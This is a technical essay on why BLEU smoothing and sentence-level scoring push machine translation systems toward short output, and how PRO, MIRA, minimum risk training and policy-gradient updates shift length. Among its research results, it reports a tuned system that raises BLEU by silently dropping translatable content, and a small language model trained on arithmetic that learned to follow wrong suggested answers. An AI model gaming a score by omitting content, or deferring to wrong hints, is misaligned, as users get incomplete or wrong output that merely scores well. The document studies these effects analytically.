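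The constant does determine how much the system gains from its first match. With a floor of 0.1, the match count goes from 0.1 to 1, which adds $\frac14\log 10$, or 0.58, to the logarithm of the score. Under BLEU+1 the count goes from 1 to 2, which adds only 0.17. The last column below gives the chance of a match at which an eleventh word repays its cost, counting only the four-word order and ignoring the brevity penalty:

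| Smoothing | Precision with no match | Gain in log score from first match | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor of 0.01 | 0.001 | 1.15 | 3% |
| Floor of 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.58 | 6% |
| Add-one | 0.125 | 0.17 | 17% |
| Exponential decay | 0.071 | 0.17 | 19% |
| Add-k with k = 5 | 0.417 | 0.05 | 44% |

Heavy smoothing weakens the incentive to produce longer translations. A system with low confidence in its next words would continue under a small floor but stop under add-one smoothing, even though an unmatched word lowers the score by about the same amount under both.

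Exponential decay is often less harsh than it looks in the table. If an output has no three-word or four-word matches, its first three-word match doubles the four-word precision as well, because the four-word order moves from the second zero to the first. The gain is then 0.35 instead of 0.17.

The museum sentence could also be translated as "the gallery will unveil an extended wing to visitors tomorrow". This matches six words of the reference, including the last four in a row. If a system stopped after "wing", the sentence would still be grammatical, but it would have only three matching words and no matching pair of adjacent words.

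| Smoothing | Full output | Stops after "wing" | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.291 | 0 | 0% |
| Floor of 0.1 | 0.291 | 0.028 | 10% |
| Exponential decay | 0.291 | 0.056 | 19% |
| BLEU+1 | 0.382 | 0.144 | 38% |

The full translation wins under every method, but BLEU+1 lets the short one keep more than a third of the score.

Chen and Cherry worried that short translations get inflated precision because their denominators are small. One method they proposed replaces the factor of one half in exponential decay with $\ln(c)/5$, where $c$ is the output length, so a longer output receives a larger artificial count. If an output lacks only a four-word match, this offsets about 30% of the pressure against adding an eleventh word. Microsoft's evaluation library uses this method.

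It is less clear whether any of this matters much in training. Chen and Cherry also tuned statistical translation systems to maximise expected sentence-level BLEU, an objective close to that of minimum risk training. With a small set of tunable weights, no two smoothing methods differed significantly, and unsmoothed BLEU did as well as the rest. On one Chinese–English test set, all the results lay between 28.9 and 29.1 BLEU. With nearly 7,000 features, smoothing helped on some test sets and hurt on another.

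They did not report output lengths, so the similar scores could come from outputs of different lengths. Their objective also weighted each sentence by the length of its reference, which reduces the influence of short sentences, where smoothing changes the score most. Nakov and colleagues, who tuned with a different method, found that changes to BLEU+1 altered output length.

### Repairs to BLEU+1

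Nakov and colleagues designed several fixes. The simplest adds one to the reference length in the brevity penalty. They reasoned that if smoothing assumes an extra matching n-gram, it should also assume the reference is one word longer.

Smoothing adds one to the denominators, which implies an extra word in the output as well. *BLEU Deconstructed* (Song, Cohn and Specia, 2013) adds one to both the reference length $r$ and the output length $c$, making the penalty $\exp\left(1-\frac{r+1}{c+1}\right)$. This raised agreement with human rankings only from 0.212 to 0.213, where 1 is full agreement.

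Another repair, which Nakov and colleagues call grounding, subtracts the precision that an output of the same length would get with no matches:

$$\left(\prod_{n=1}^{4}\frac{m_n+1}{h_n+1}\right)^{1/4}-\left(\prod_{n=1}^{4}\frac{1}{h_n+1}\right)^{1/4}$$

They also tried unclipping the brevity penalty, an idea they took from He and Deng. The factor $e^{1-r/c}$ then continues above 1 when the output is longer than the reference and becomes a bonus for length. Here are the repairs on the museum example, where the eleventh word is one more that doesn't match:

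| Words | BLEU+1 | Reference plus one | Both lengths plus one | Grounded | Unclipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.651 | 0.565 | 0.687 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| 8 | 0.672 | 0.593 | **0.691** | 0.567 | 0.672 |
| 9 | **0.680** | 0.608 | 0.688 | **0.574** | **0.680** |
| 10 | 0.679 | **0.614** | 0.679 | 0.573 | 0.679 |
| 11 | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.613 | 0.517 | 0.672 |

Adding one to the reference length moves the peak to ten words, the true reference length. Adding one to both lengths, as Song and colleagues do, moves it back to eight, the same as under plain BLEU. Their version restores the balance of plain BLEU more faithfully, but adding one only to the reference length is better here for getting output of the right length, because cutting unmatched words raises the plain BLEU score.

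As a side effect, the lopsided version barely penalizes padding by one word. A perfect copy of the ten-word reference scores 0.905, and the same copy with a meaningless eleventh word scores 0.904.

Grounding doesn't change the length at which the score peaks. For a fixed set of matches, it multiplies the score at every length by the same factor, 0.84 in this example, so it can't change whether adding an unmatched word raises the score. It does increase the relative gain from additional matches, especially for poor translations. At a given length, going from one isolated matching word to two raises BLEU+1 by 11% and the grounded score by 67%. Heavy smoothing removes some of the incentive to continue a translation, and grounding partly restores it.

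Unclipping leaves the peak at nine words but nearly removes the drop beyond the reference length. Adding an eleventh word lowers the score by 1% instead of 10%. A system with even a modest chance of further matches would then gain little by stopping.

Another fix from He and Deng uses the length of the whole corpus. After each round of tuning, it multiplies every reference length by the total reference length divided by the total output length. For example, if the last round's output was 4% too short, the next round compares each sentence's length with a reference length increased by about 4%.

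### Google's GLEU

GLEU, the smaller of pooled n-gram precision and recall, needs no smoothing. With $M$ matches in total, $H$ n-grams in the output and $R$ in the reference, it is

$$\text{GLEU}=\min\left(\frac{M}{H},\frac{M}{R}\right)=\frac{M}{\max(H,R)}$$

Because the counts are pooled, a missing four-word match can't make the score zero. Only an output with no matching word gets zero.

Google's GLEU shares its name with other metrics. Courtney Napoles and colleagues published a GLEU for grammatical error correction in 2015, and Andrew Mutton and colleagues used the name in 2007 for a measure of fluency. The "gleu" option in OpenAI's and Microsoft's fine-tuning services is Google's version.

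In the museum example, the reference has 34 n-grams and the output matches 22 of them. GLEU is 22/34, or 0.647, for outputs of seven to ten words. It falls to 0.529 at six words, because the output has lost a matching word, and to 0.579 at eleven, because the output is longer than the reference. Below the reference length, an unmatched word does not change GLEU, so adding a word is worthwhile if it has any chance of matching.

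GLEU seems to remove the preference for short output, but only when the reference length is known. When it isn't, an added word gains about $q/p$ divided by the length from its chance of matching, and loses about 1 divided by the length if the output is already at least as long as the reference. The best length therefore follows the same $q/p$ rule as for BLEU. In GLEU, unmatched words don't lower the score while the output is shorter than the reference. In BLEU they do, but the brevity penalty roughly cancels that loss.

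BLEU and GLEU can differ in the ratio of the chance that a new n-gram matches to the precision so far. BLEU averages the ratios of the four n-gram orders equally, whereas GLEU pools the counts and so gives more weight to single words and pairs, which match more often. Suppose a 20-word output has 12, 7, 4 and 2 matches at the four orders, and the next word adds a match with probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. The ratio is about 0.25 for BLEU and 0.33 for GLEU, so GLEU would favour slightly longer output than BLEU, though still shorter than the median reference.

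## Why does scoring sentence by sentence give shorter output than scoring a whole corpus?

BLEU favours output shorter than the median reference when the length of a single reference is uncertain. Over a whole test set, most of that uncertainty cancels out because some references are longer than expected and others are shorter.

In the earlier example, with references of 17 to 23 words and a match ratio $q/p$ of 0.3, the best output had 19 words, 5% below the mean reference length. When BLEU scores 1,000 such sentences together, their references total 20,000 words on average. If the lengths vary independently, the standard deviation of that total is only about 63 words. The same hedging rule then gives a best total of about 19,967 words, a length ratio of 0.998 instead of 0.95.

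### Only the totals count

Corpus-level BLEU has a single brevity penalty, which compares the total output length $C$ with the total reference length $R$. As before, suppose BLEU used one n-gram order. Let $P$ be the precision over the whole corpus and $q$ the probability that an added word matches. When $C$ is close to $R$, the word changes the logarithm of BLEU by about

$$\Delta\log\text{BLEU}\approx\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{C}\cdot\dfrac{q}{P} & \text{if } C<R\\[2ex]\dfrac{1}{C}\left(\dfrac{q}{P}-1\right) & \text{if } C\ge R\end{cases}$$

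While the total output length is below the reference total $R$, adding any word with some chance of matching raises the score. Once the output reaches $R$, adding a word raises the score only if it is more likely to match than the average word already there. Additional words are usually less likely to match than that, so the best total output length is $R$.

Corpus BLEU computes the brevity penalty from total lengths, so surplus words in one sentence make up for missing words in another. Suppose two references have ten words each and the outputs have eight and twelve. Sentence by sentence, the eight-word output gets a brevity penalty of 0.78, and the twelve-word output gets no credit for its extra words. When the two are scored as a corpus, the outputs and the references both total 20 words, so there is no penalty.

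### Three suspects for short output

Nakov and colleagues measured the difference in phrase-based Arabic–English systems, which use an older statistical method to assemble translations from stored phrases. Such a system ranks candidate translations by a weighted sum of features, including phrase probabilities, a fluency score and the number of words. Tuning sets the weights using a small set of sentences with reference translations. Because one weight applies to the number of words, tuning can change output length directly.

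The study compared three tuning methods. Minimum error rate training (MERT) searches for the weights that give the highest corpus-level BLEU. Cherry and Foster report in *Batch Tuning Strategies for Statistical Machine Translation* that MERT has trouble with more than about 30 features, so researchers developed alternatives. The margin infused relaxed algorithm (MIRA) goes through the sentences one at a time and adjusts the weights so that a good candidate translation outranks worse ones by a margin that depends on the difference in BLEU. Pairwise ranking optimization (PRO) trains a classifier to rank pairs of candidates for the same sentence by BLEU+1 score.

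MIRA scores single sentences, but it can approximate corpus-level BLEU using a method from Chiang, Marton and Resnik (2008), *Online Large-Margin Training of Syntactic and Structural Translation Features*. The method keeps running totals of the matches, n-grams and lengths in recent output, adds a candidate's counts to them, and computes BLEU on the sum. After each sentence it multiplies the updated totals by 0.9, so they settle at about nine sentences' worth of text.

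Scoring with a pseudo-corpus helps correct earlier short output, because an extra word lowers the score less when the running total is too short. Suppose the pseudo-corpus holds nine 20-word references and its output is 5% too short. If the current output is already 20 words long, the same as its reference, one more unmatched word lowers the score by only 0.02%. If the running total were already long enough, the same word would lower the score by more than 0.5%.

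Nakov and colleagues used three setups. One tuned and tested on texts from the NIST evaluations, with four references per sentence. Another used talks from the IWSLT evaluation, with one reference, and the third swapped the tuning and test sets of the talks. Averaged over three runs, the length ratios on the tuning sets were:

| Method | Score | NIST | Talks | Talks, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
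| PRO | BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| MIRA | BLEU+1 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.974 |
| PRO | Pseudo-corpus BLEU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MIRA | Pseudo-corpus BLEU | 1.006 | 1.002 | 0.998 |
| MERT | Corpus-level BLEU | 0.997 | 1.005 | 1.003 |

PRO normally uses BLEU+1 and MIRA normally uses pseudo-corpus BLEU, so the experiment swapped their scores. Both methods gave short output with BLEU+1 and output of about the right length with pseudo-corpus BLEU. The score therefore explains most of the difference in length, although PRO still gave shorter output than MIRA with BLEU+1, especially on the talks.

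Nakov and colleagues suspected that the way PRO chooses training pairs might also shorten the output. For each sentence, PRO samples 5,000 pairs, discards those whose scores differ by 0.05 or less, and keeps the 50 with the largest differences. Candidates of extreme length score badly, so they appear often in these pairs. If most of them are too long, the classifier may learn to prefer shorter translations. But removing the threshold, choosing the 50 pairs at random, or doing both barely changed the length ratio, except on the talks, where doing both raised it from 0.958 to 0.967. Nakov and colleagues answer "no" to this explanation in their slides, but in their paper they still attribute part of the bias to PRO.

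### Separating smoothing from sentence-level scoring

Replacing BLEU+1 with pseudo-corpus BLEU changes two things at once, because it removes the add-one smoothing and also pools the sentences. Nakov and colleagues therefore also tried PRO with unsmoothed sentence-level BLEU and with several repairs to BLEU+1. The table gives the length ratio on the tuning set, followed by the change in corpus-level BLEU on the test set compared with ordinary PRO:

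| Score used by PRO | NIST | Talks | Talks, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| Unsmoothed | 0.987, +0.13 | 0.970, +0.12 | 0.953, +0.04 |
| Grounded | 0.986, +0.17 | 0.975, +0.14 | 0.967, +0.30 |
| Reference plus one | 0.988, +0.20 | 0.987, +0.04 | 0.991, +0.65 |
| Reference plus one, grounded | 0.992, +0.34 | 0.996, −0.01 | 1.003, +0.62 |
| Scaled reference | 0.984, +0.05 | 0.975, +0.05 | 0.972, +0.30 |
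| Unclipped penalty | 0.992, +0.36 | 1.024, −0.71 | 1.033, −0.05 |
| Unclipped and scaled | 0.993, +0.37 | 1.030, −0.92 | 1.037, −0.36 |
| Pseudo-corpus BLEU | 1.000, +0.14 | 1.000, −0.14 | 1.000, +0.29 |

Dropping the smoothing removed about a third of the shortfall on NIST, slightly less on the talks, and almost none on the swapped talks. Scoring each sentence alone therefore seems to matter more than smoothing. The comparison is imperfect because unsmoothed BLEU gives many candidates a score of zero, and PRO can't learn from a pair in which both score zero.

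Adding one to the reference length worked much better, but this doesn't prove that smoothing caused the short output. For a 20-word reference, this change raises the target length by 5%, which is about the size of the shortfall, and it would lengthen the output whatever had made it short.

Scaling the references left more than half of the shortfall in place. (The formula printed in the paper would shrink the references after a short round, although the paper describes stretching them.) Scaling can't remove the whole shortfall because the correction gets weaker as the output gets longer. Suppose PRO produces 0.958 times as many words as its target, and each round scales the original reference lengths. If the length ratio settles at $\rho$, the stretched target is $1/\rho$ times the reference length, so $\rho=0.958/\rho$ and $\rho$ is 0.979. The measured ratio was 0.975.

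Unclipping the penalty made the output longer than the reference in both setups with a single reference. With four references, the ratio of output length to reference length stayed below 1, probably in part because the closest-reference rule often lets a longer output be compared with a longer reference.

The right length did not guarantee the best translation score. In all three setups, pseudo-corpus BLEU produced output of perfect length on the tuning set, but at least one repaired sentence-level score did better on the test set. On the unswapped talks, the test references were less wordy than the tuning references, so pseudo-corpus BLEU's output was 1.1% too long, which lost it 0.14 BLEU. On that setup, ordinary PRO had the highest test BLEU of the five systems in the first table, even though its output was short.

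Nakov and colleagues therefore limit their claim about short output to the tuning set. In their NIST data, the tuning references have about 1.25 English words for each Arabic word, but the references for another test set have only 1.18. A system tuned on the wordier references produced output that was too long for that test set, even with ordinary PRO.

The short output also earned what the training score offered. These are the tuning-set results for PRO:

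| Setup | Average sentence score: tuned on BLEU+1 | Average sentence score: tuned on pseudo-corpus BLEU | Corpus-level BLEU: tuned on BLEU+1 | Corpus-level BLEU: tuned on pseudo-corpus BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 46.20 | 45.83 | 45.65 | 45.83 |
| Talks | 32.03 | 31.50 | 26.96 | 27.06 |
| Talks, swapped | 31.35 | 30.73 | 26.08 | 26.15 |

In every setup, the system tuned on BLEU+1 had a higher average sentence score and a lower corpus-level score. The same was true of MIRA, except on NIST, where the BLEU+1 version scored higher on both measures. The short output therefore resulted from the score used for tuning, not from a failure of tuning.

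### When something other than the score sets the length

In their next study, *A Tale about PRO and Monsters* (Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel, 2013), the group found the opposite problem when they tuned PRO on only the longest half of the NIST tuning sentences. They expected less shortening, because adding one to a count matters less when the count is large, but test BLEU fell from 47.8 to 44.7.

In the first round, the better candidate in each pair was slightly longer on average, so PRO learned to produce output that was too long. By the third round, the worse candidates averaged 261 words, compared with 53 for the references. PRO gives priority to pairs with large score differences and keeps candidates from all earlier rounds, so these very long candidates, or "monsters", stayed in the training data and displaced useful comparisons.

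PRO did even worse with pseudo-corpus BLEU, reaching only 21.35 BLEU, while MIRA reached 47.59 with BLEU+1. This suggests that BLEU+1 did not cause PRO's poor results. Discarding pairs whose lengths differed by more than ten words brought PRO back to about 48. A corpus-level score therefore gives the right length only if the training algorithm is stable enough to reach it.

Output length also depends on the tuning sentences. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015), in *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, compared MERT with a version of PRO that had the monster problem fixed. Across their tuning sets, the verbosity of the output (target words per source word) had a correlation with that of the references of 0.98 for MERT but only 0.44 for PRO. PRO's length ratio also rose with the length of the source sentences.

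They then tuned PRO on different parts of one Arabic–English set and measured the length ratio on a separate test set:

| Tuning sentences | One reference | Several references |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest half | 0.894 | 0.961 |
| Middle half | 0.950 | 0.977 |
| Longest half | 0.969 | 0.980 |
| All | 0.934 | 0.972 |

Guzmán and colleagues attribute PRO's sensitivity to sentence length to add-one smoothing, which distorts small counts most. Sentence-level scoring could cause this sensitivity even without smoothing, because stopping one word early shortens a ten-word sentence by 10% but a forty-word sentence by only 2.5%. Longer Arabic sentences also have wordier English reference translations, so tuning on them makes the output wordier. The experiment doesn't separate these causes.

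With one reference, tuning on the longest half also raised BLEU from 28.9 to 29.5, about as much as adding one to the reference length. Nakov and Vogel (2017), in *Robust Tuning Datasets for Statistical Machine Translation*, likewise report that tuning on the longest half works about as well as fixing the smoothing and takes half the time.

MERT matches the length of the tuning references by learning a roughly fixed number of output words per source word. That ratio is wrong for a test set whose translators were more or less wordy. Scoring a whole corpus removes the uncertainty about individual sentences, but not the uncertainty about how wordy the test set's translators were.

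### Saving words on hard sentences

Because corpus-level scoring counts only totals, a system can also raise its score by leaving words out where they are unlikely to match and adding them where they are likely to. In *Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms*, Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues describe three cases of this from their own work on statistical systems. BLEU lacks the property they call decomposability, which requires that improving one sentence always raises the overall score and making one worse always lowers it.

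One case involved a mixture of news articles and weblogs. They tuned one system for each genre and another on both together, using corpus-level BLEU:

| Test text | Separate systems: BLEU | Separate systems: length ratio | One mixed system: BLEU | One mixed system: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 51.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 | 1.14 |
| Weblogs | 16.8 | 0.95 | 16.3 | 0.87 |
| Both | 30.4 | 0.96 | 31.5 | 0.97 |

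The mixed system scored worse on each genre separately but better on the two combined. It produced about 1.35 English words per Arabic word in both genres, which was too many for the news references and too few for the weblog references. News was easier to translate, so the extra words appeared in the genre where they matched the references more often. This did not require identifying the genre of each sentence.

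Chiang and colleagues let a Chinese–English system skip whole sentences and tuned it for BLEU. It left out 8.6% of the test input and scored 39.1, compared with 39.3 for the system that translated everything. The difference was not statistically significant, although a reader would certainly notice the missing sentences.

When the system was allowed to skip individual words instead, it skipped 7.7% of them and BLEU rose to 40.1. Some omissions were sensible, because Chinese has function words with no English counterpart, but others removed content the system could translate. For a headline about urban construction becoming a new hotspot for foreign investment in Qinghai, the output was "become new foreign investment hotspot", which leaves out urban construction and Qinghai. The number of matching n-grams also rose, so higher precision on a shorter text can't explain the whole gain.

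Even a significance test can give misleading results when it scores one change at a time. In the sign test, researchers replace one sentence at a time in a baseline system's output and check whether BLEU rises. If the baseline is slightly longer than the reference overall, its extra words can offset the brevity penalty for any one short replacement, but not for all of them together. Chiang and colleagues compared two versions of a system, with length ratios of 1.02 and 0.97, and each was significantly better than the other according to the test.

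They proposed a stricter brevity penalty, in which surplus words in one sentence cannot make up for missing words elsewhere:

$$\text{BP}_{\text{strict}}=\exp\left(1-\frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sum_i\min(c_i,r_i)}\right)$$

Here $c_i$ and $r_i$ are the output and reference lengths of sentence $i$. Under this penalty, the system that skipped whole sentences dropped to 34.5, while the system that translated everything scored 36.9. After tuning for the stricter score, the first system almost never skipped a sentence, and the share of skipped words in the other fell to 5.0%. The stricter score also agreed better with human judges, with an average correlation of 0.72 instead of 0.67. The organisers of a Chinese evaluation campaign adopted it, as Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2009) describe in *Introduction to China’s CWMT2008 Machine Translation Evaluation*.

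The repair has a likely cost that Chiang and colleagues don't discuss. An added word now eases the penalty only if that sentence's own output is still shorter than its reference. When the reference length is uncertain, this happens with probability $1-F(c)$, where $F(c)$ is again the share of plausible references with at most $c$ words. The expected gain is then roughly

$$\frac{1}{C}\left[\frac{q}{P}-F(c)\right]$$

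which has the same form as the rule for a single sentence. In the example with references of 17 to 23 words, the best length is again 19. The stricter penalty stops a system from sacrificing whole sentences, but it should also bring back the reason to stop each one slightly early. Chiang and colleagues give no length ratios for the systems they tuned with it, so whether this happens in practice is unknown.

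### Document-level minimum risk training

Minimum risk training of neural systems normally uses sentence-level BLEU, so it should also tend to stop early. Saunders, Stahlberg and Byrne (2020), in *Using Context in Neural Machine Translation Training Objectives*, replaced that score with BLEU computed over a small group of sentences.

For each sentence in a training batch, the model samples $N$ translations. Ten sentences with eight samples each could form more than a billion different documents. Saunders and colleagues build only $N$. They sort each sentence's samples by a score such as sentence-level BLEU, then put the best sample for each sentence in one document, the second-best in another, and so on. They then compute BLEU for each document and use it as the score of every sample in that document.

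They continued the training of an English–German model that started at 42.7 BLEU. These are the results with batches of randomly chosen sentences and with batches drawn from a single real document:

| Training score | Samples per sentence | Random batches | Real documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-level BLEU | 4 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| Sentence-level BLEU | 8 | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| Document BLEU, sorted samples | 4 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
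| Document BLEU, sorted samples | 8 | 43.7 | 43.9 |

Document scoring helped most when there were few samples. It also worked without smoothing, which the sentence-level version needed.

Saunders and colleagues didn't report output lengths or brevity penalties, so we can't tell from these gains whether document scoring corrected the length. Their experiment with translation edit rate (TER) suggests another explanation for at least part of the improvement. TER counts the edits needed to turn an output into the reference, so lower is better. Because edits add up across sentences, pooling them doesn't give a system a new way to make up for a short output in one sentence with a long one in another. Yet document scoring improved TER from 39.2 to about 39, while sentence-level scoring made it worse. Saunders and colleagues think that pooled scores are less noisy, which would help with BLEU too.

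There are also two reasons to expect some shortening to remain. First, a batch held only around 500 tokens, or roughly 20 sentences. For 20 sentences like those in the 17-to-23-word example, the hedging rule gives a length ratio of about 0.99, closer to 1 than for a single sentence but not as close as for a large corpus. Second, samples were sorted by sentence-level BLEU, so if a slightly short sample scored best, it went into the best document and training raised its probability. Combining samples at random would avoid this, but with eight samples it gave only 43.1 BLEU on random batches and 43.0 on real documents.

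Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training*, later used the method for medical abstracts. In their training data, some English sentences begin with an article title that is missing from the German translation. After ordinary training on this data, the model translated one English title as the single word "Zusammenfassung" ("summary"). After document-level training, it translated the whole title. The example shows that training on BLEU can restore missing content, but Saunders and Byrne didn't compare it with sentence-level training or report length ratios, so it's unclear whether scoring whole documents caused the improvement.

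## How do minimum risk training and policy gradients move output length?

Minimum risk training and policy gradients have no separate control for length. Each update raises the probability of some whole outputs and lowers that of others, so the average length changes if the favoured outputs are longer or shorter than the rest.

### One update, step by step

Suppose a model translates the museum sentence in only three ways, each with probability one third. All three begin "the museum will open its new wing for". The first ends there, the second adds "guests", and the third adds "guests soon".

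The update scores each sampled output, subtracts the average score and changes the output's probability in proportion to the difference. The table uses a step size at which an output 0.01 above average becomes 10% more probable:

| Output length | Plain BLEU minus average | New probability | BLEU+1 minus average | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +0.0071 | 35.7% | −0.0046 | 31.8% |
| 9 | +0.0018 | 33.9% | +0.0029 | 34.3% |
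| 10 | −0.0089 | 30.4% | +0.0017 | 33.9% |
| Mean length after the update | | 8.95 | | 9.02 |

The update acts on every word of an output and on its end-of-sentence token. The eight opening words occur in every output, and their updates cancel because the differences from the average score add up to zero. Only the probabilities of stopping or continuing change. Under plain BLEU, the probability of stopping rises from 33% to 36% after "for" and from 50% to 53% after "guests". Under BLEU+1, the probability of stopping after "for" falls slightly.

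When an output earns an above-average reward, the update raises the probability of stopping where that output stopped and of continuing at every earlier position. A long output with a good score therefore makes later outputs longer. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues instead that an above-average reward discourages longer output, because it raises the probability of stopping where the output stopped.

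### The covariance rule

Let $w(y)$ be the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of output $y$, and $L(y)$ the length of that output. The new probabilities must still add up to 1, so $w$ averages 1 under the old model. The change in mean length is then

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[L]=\mathbb{E}[wL]-\mathbb{E}[L]=\text{Cov}(w,L)$$

If the factor is $1+\eta\,(B-\bar B)$, where $B$ is the reward, $\bar B$ its average and $\eta$ the step size, this becomes

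$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[L]=\eta\,\text{Cov}(B,L)$$

Training raises mean output length when longer outputs tend to score better, and lowers it when they tend to score worse. For equally likely outputs of 8, 9 and 10 words, the covariance between length and score is a third of the gap between the longest and the shortest output's scores. This covariance is about −0.005 with plain BLEU and +0.002 with BLEU+1, so the same model's outputs get shorter under plain BLEU and longer under BLEU+1.

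The first equation holds for any measurable property of the output. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive this general form in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and note that it is known in biology as the Price equation, which describes how selection changes the average of a trait. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers, and put a suggested answer in each prompt. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model later followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The summed covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change, on a scale where 1 means the model always follows the suggestion.

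In *IAPO*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) add a bonus for words that help to determine the final answer to a problem. They prove that for a small step, the difference in expected length between their method and ordinary GRPO is proportional to the covariance between length and this bonus. Longer answers contain more filler, so the covariance should be negative. On one set of arithmetic problems, the method cut a model's average answer from 156 tokens to 84.

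For BLEU training, the rule gives only the direction of the next step, and the final length may not follow it. If the BLEU+1 update in the example is repeated many times, mean length rises from 9 to about 9.3 words and then returns to 9, because the nine-word output has the highest score.

The version that includes reward is also only approximate for a real model. A plain policy gradient changes the probabilities of frequent outputs more than those of rare ones because it samples them more often. Choshen and colleagues argue that much of the gain from such training comes from a more peaked distribution, in which the model puts more probability on its most probable words. If a model's most probable outputs are shorter than its average sample, this peaking alone would shorten the samples, whatever the reward. It might not change the output of beam search, which already looks for the most probable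 translations.

Finally, a few extreme samples can dominate a covariance. Suppose the model also produces a 20-word output that matches the same seven words but no others, for a BLEU+1 score of 0.33. With four equally likely outputs, the covariance goes from +0.002 to −0.72. Most of the resulting fall in mean length comes from making the 20-word output less likely, which is an improvement. But the model uses the same parameters for all its outputs, so it may also learn to end ordinary ones sooner.

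### The candidate set in minimum risk training

In minimum risk training (MRT), the exponent $\alpha$ controls how much the model's probabilities affect the candidates' weights. Shen and colleagues set it to 0.005. At that value, if one candidate's log-probability is 20 higher than another's, it is about 500 million times as probable under the model, but its weight is only $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1, times as large. Shen and colleagues also remove duplicates, so a translation that the model samples thirty times counts once.

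The candidates therefore have almost equal weights, and a rare, long sample influences length almost as much as the model's most probable translation. Updates also continue after one candidate has become much more probable than the others. With $\alpha=1$, the update shrinks once one candidate has nearly all the weight, but with $\alpha=0.005$, a candidate that is 148 times as probable as its rival has only 2.5% more weight, so training keeps pushing their probabilities apart.

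Shen and colleagues found that $\alpha$ strongly affects translation quality. On their Chinese–English validation set, setting it to 0.005 gave higher BLEU than 0.0001 and much higher BLEU than 0.1.

The candidate set also contains the reference, which always has the best possible score. Including it makes the covariance more positive if the samples are shorter than the reference on average, and more negative if they are longer. In both cases, this moves the model's output length towards that of the reference. Adding the ten-word reference to the three museum outputs changes the plain BLEU covariance from −0.005 to +0.062.

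This pull is much weaker in a large candidate set. Shen and colleagues sampled up to 100 candidates because BLEU rose with more candidates up to that number, but usually not beyond it. If 100 candidates had the same average length, average score and covariance as the three museum outputs, adding the reference would change the covariance only from −0.005 to −0.002, and training would still shorten the output.

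Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) left the reference out of the candidate set in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* because including it could destabilise training. The objective depends only on the candidates' relative probabilities, so a model can satisfy it by giving nearly every candidate a low probability and the reference a slightly higher one. This ruins the candidates the model generates next.

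They also divided each candidate's log-probability by its number of words, which is similar to using an $\alpha$ of 0.05 for a 20-word candidate and 0.025 for a 40-word one. This stops long candidates from losing weight merely because their probabilities are products of more factors.

Shen and colleagues also cap the length of a sample. A candidate that reaches the cap enters the set without an end-of-sentence token. It usually scores badly because it is far longer than the reference, so the update makes its words less probable and discourages overlong output. If the cap is too low for a long sentence, the cut-off candidates may be the best in the set, and raising their probability does not train the model where to stop.

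### Sampling or beam search

Edunov and colleagues usually generated candidates with beam search instead of random sampling. Beam search tends to produce shorter candidates than random sampling, and it did so in all four of Müller and Sennrich's language pairs.

A set of short candidates doesn't necessarily make the model's output shorter. If the longer candidates in the beam score better, the covariance between length and score is positive and mean length rises. But the update can only directly reward lengths that occur among the candidates. Soubki and colleagues make the same point about their simulations, in which a trait that appears in no output cannot spread, however strongly it would correlate with the reward.

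Training without a baseline can cause a more serious problem when the outputs come from beam search. BLEU is never negative, so each update raises the probability of every output that scores above zero. With random sampling, this does no harm on average, because a frequently sampled output loses probability whenever the model samples something else. Beam search returns the same few outputs each time, so training reinforces them along with their length.

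Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the two with a policy gradient and no baseline. Random sampling gave higher BLEU on all three language pairs:

| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| Policy gradient, beam search | 27.06 | 34.25 | 24.42 |
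| Policy gradient, random sampling | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |

Edunov and colleagues found the opposite with minimum risk training (MRT), where beam candidates gave better validation scores at every set size they tried. The missing baseline may explain part of the disagreement, since MRT compares candidates with each other, which gives it a built-in baseline. Wu and colleagues think beam outputs are too similar for the model to learn much from. Neither study reported output lengths.

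### A baseline for each sentence

The gradient that Shen and colleagues derive for minimum risk training (MRT) subtracts the average loss of a sentence's candidate translations from each candidate's loss. Kiegeland and Kreutzer note that this acts much like a policy-gradient baseline. The gradient therefore compares each translation only with other translations of the same sentence.

If the baseline is a running average over all sentences, every sample for a hard sentence may score below it. The update then makes whichever output was sampled less probable, whether it was too short, too long or the right length. These errors cancel over many samples if the samples come from the current model, but they add noise.

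Donato, Yu and colleagues (2022) checked this in *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation*, using ten English sentences translated into Chinese. When they compared each score with the training batch average, the sign of the reward depended mostly on the source sentence and much less on translation quality. They instead subtracted each sentence's average score and divided by the standard deviation of its scores. In their tests, this change contributed more to the improvement than the other new part of their method. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that a learned baseline made almost no difference, and suggested that their model's samples were already similar enough to give a stable estimate.

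Subtracting the average doesn't change the covariance of reward and length, but dividing by the standard deviation does. In the museum example, the covariance goes from −0.005 to −0.80 for plain BLEU and from +0.002 to +0.63 for BLEU+1. Differences in BLEU that were too small to matter then produce a full-sized update. With real samples the effect is usually weaker, because the candidates also differ in wording and most of the spread in their scores may be unrelated to length. The effect could grow late in training, when the samples are nearly identical except for where they stop.

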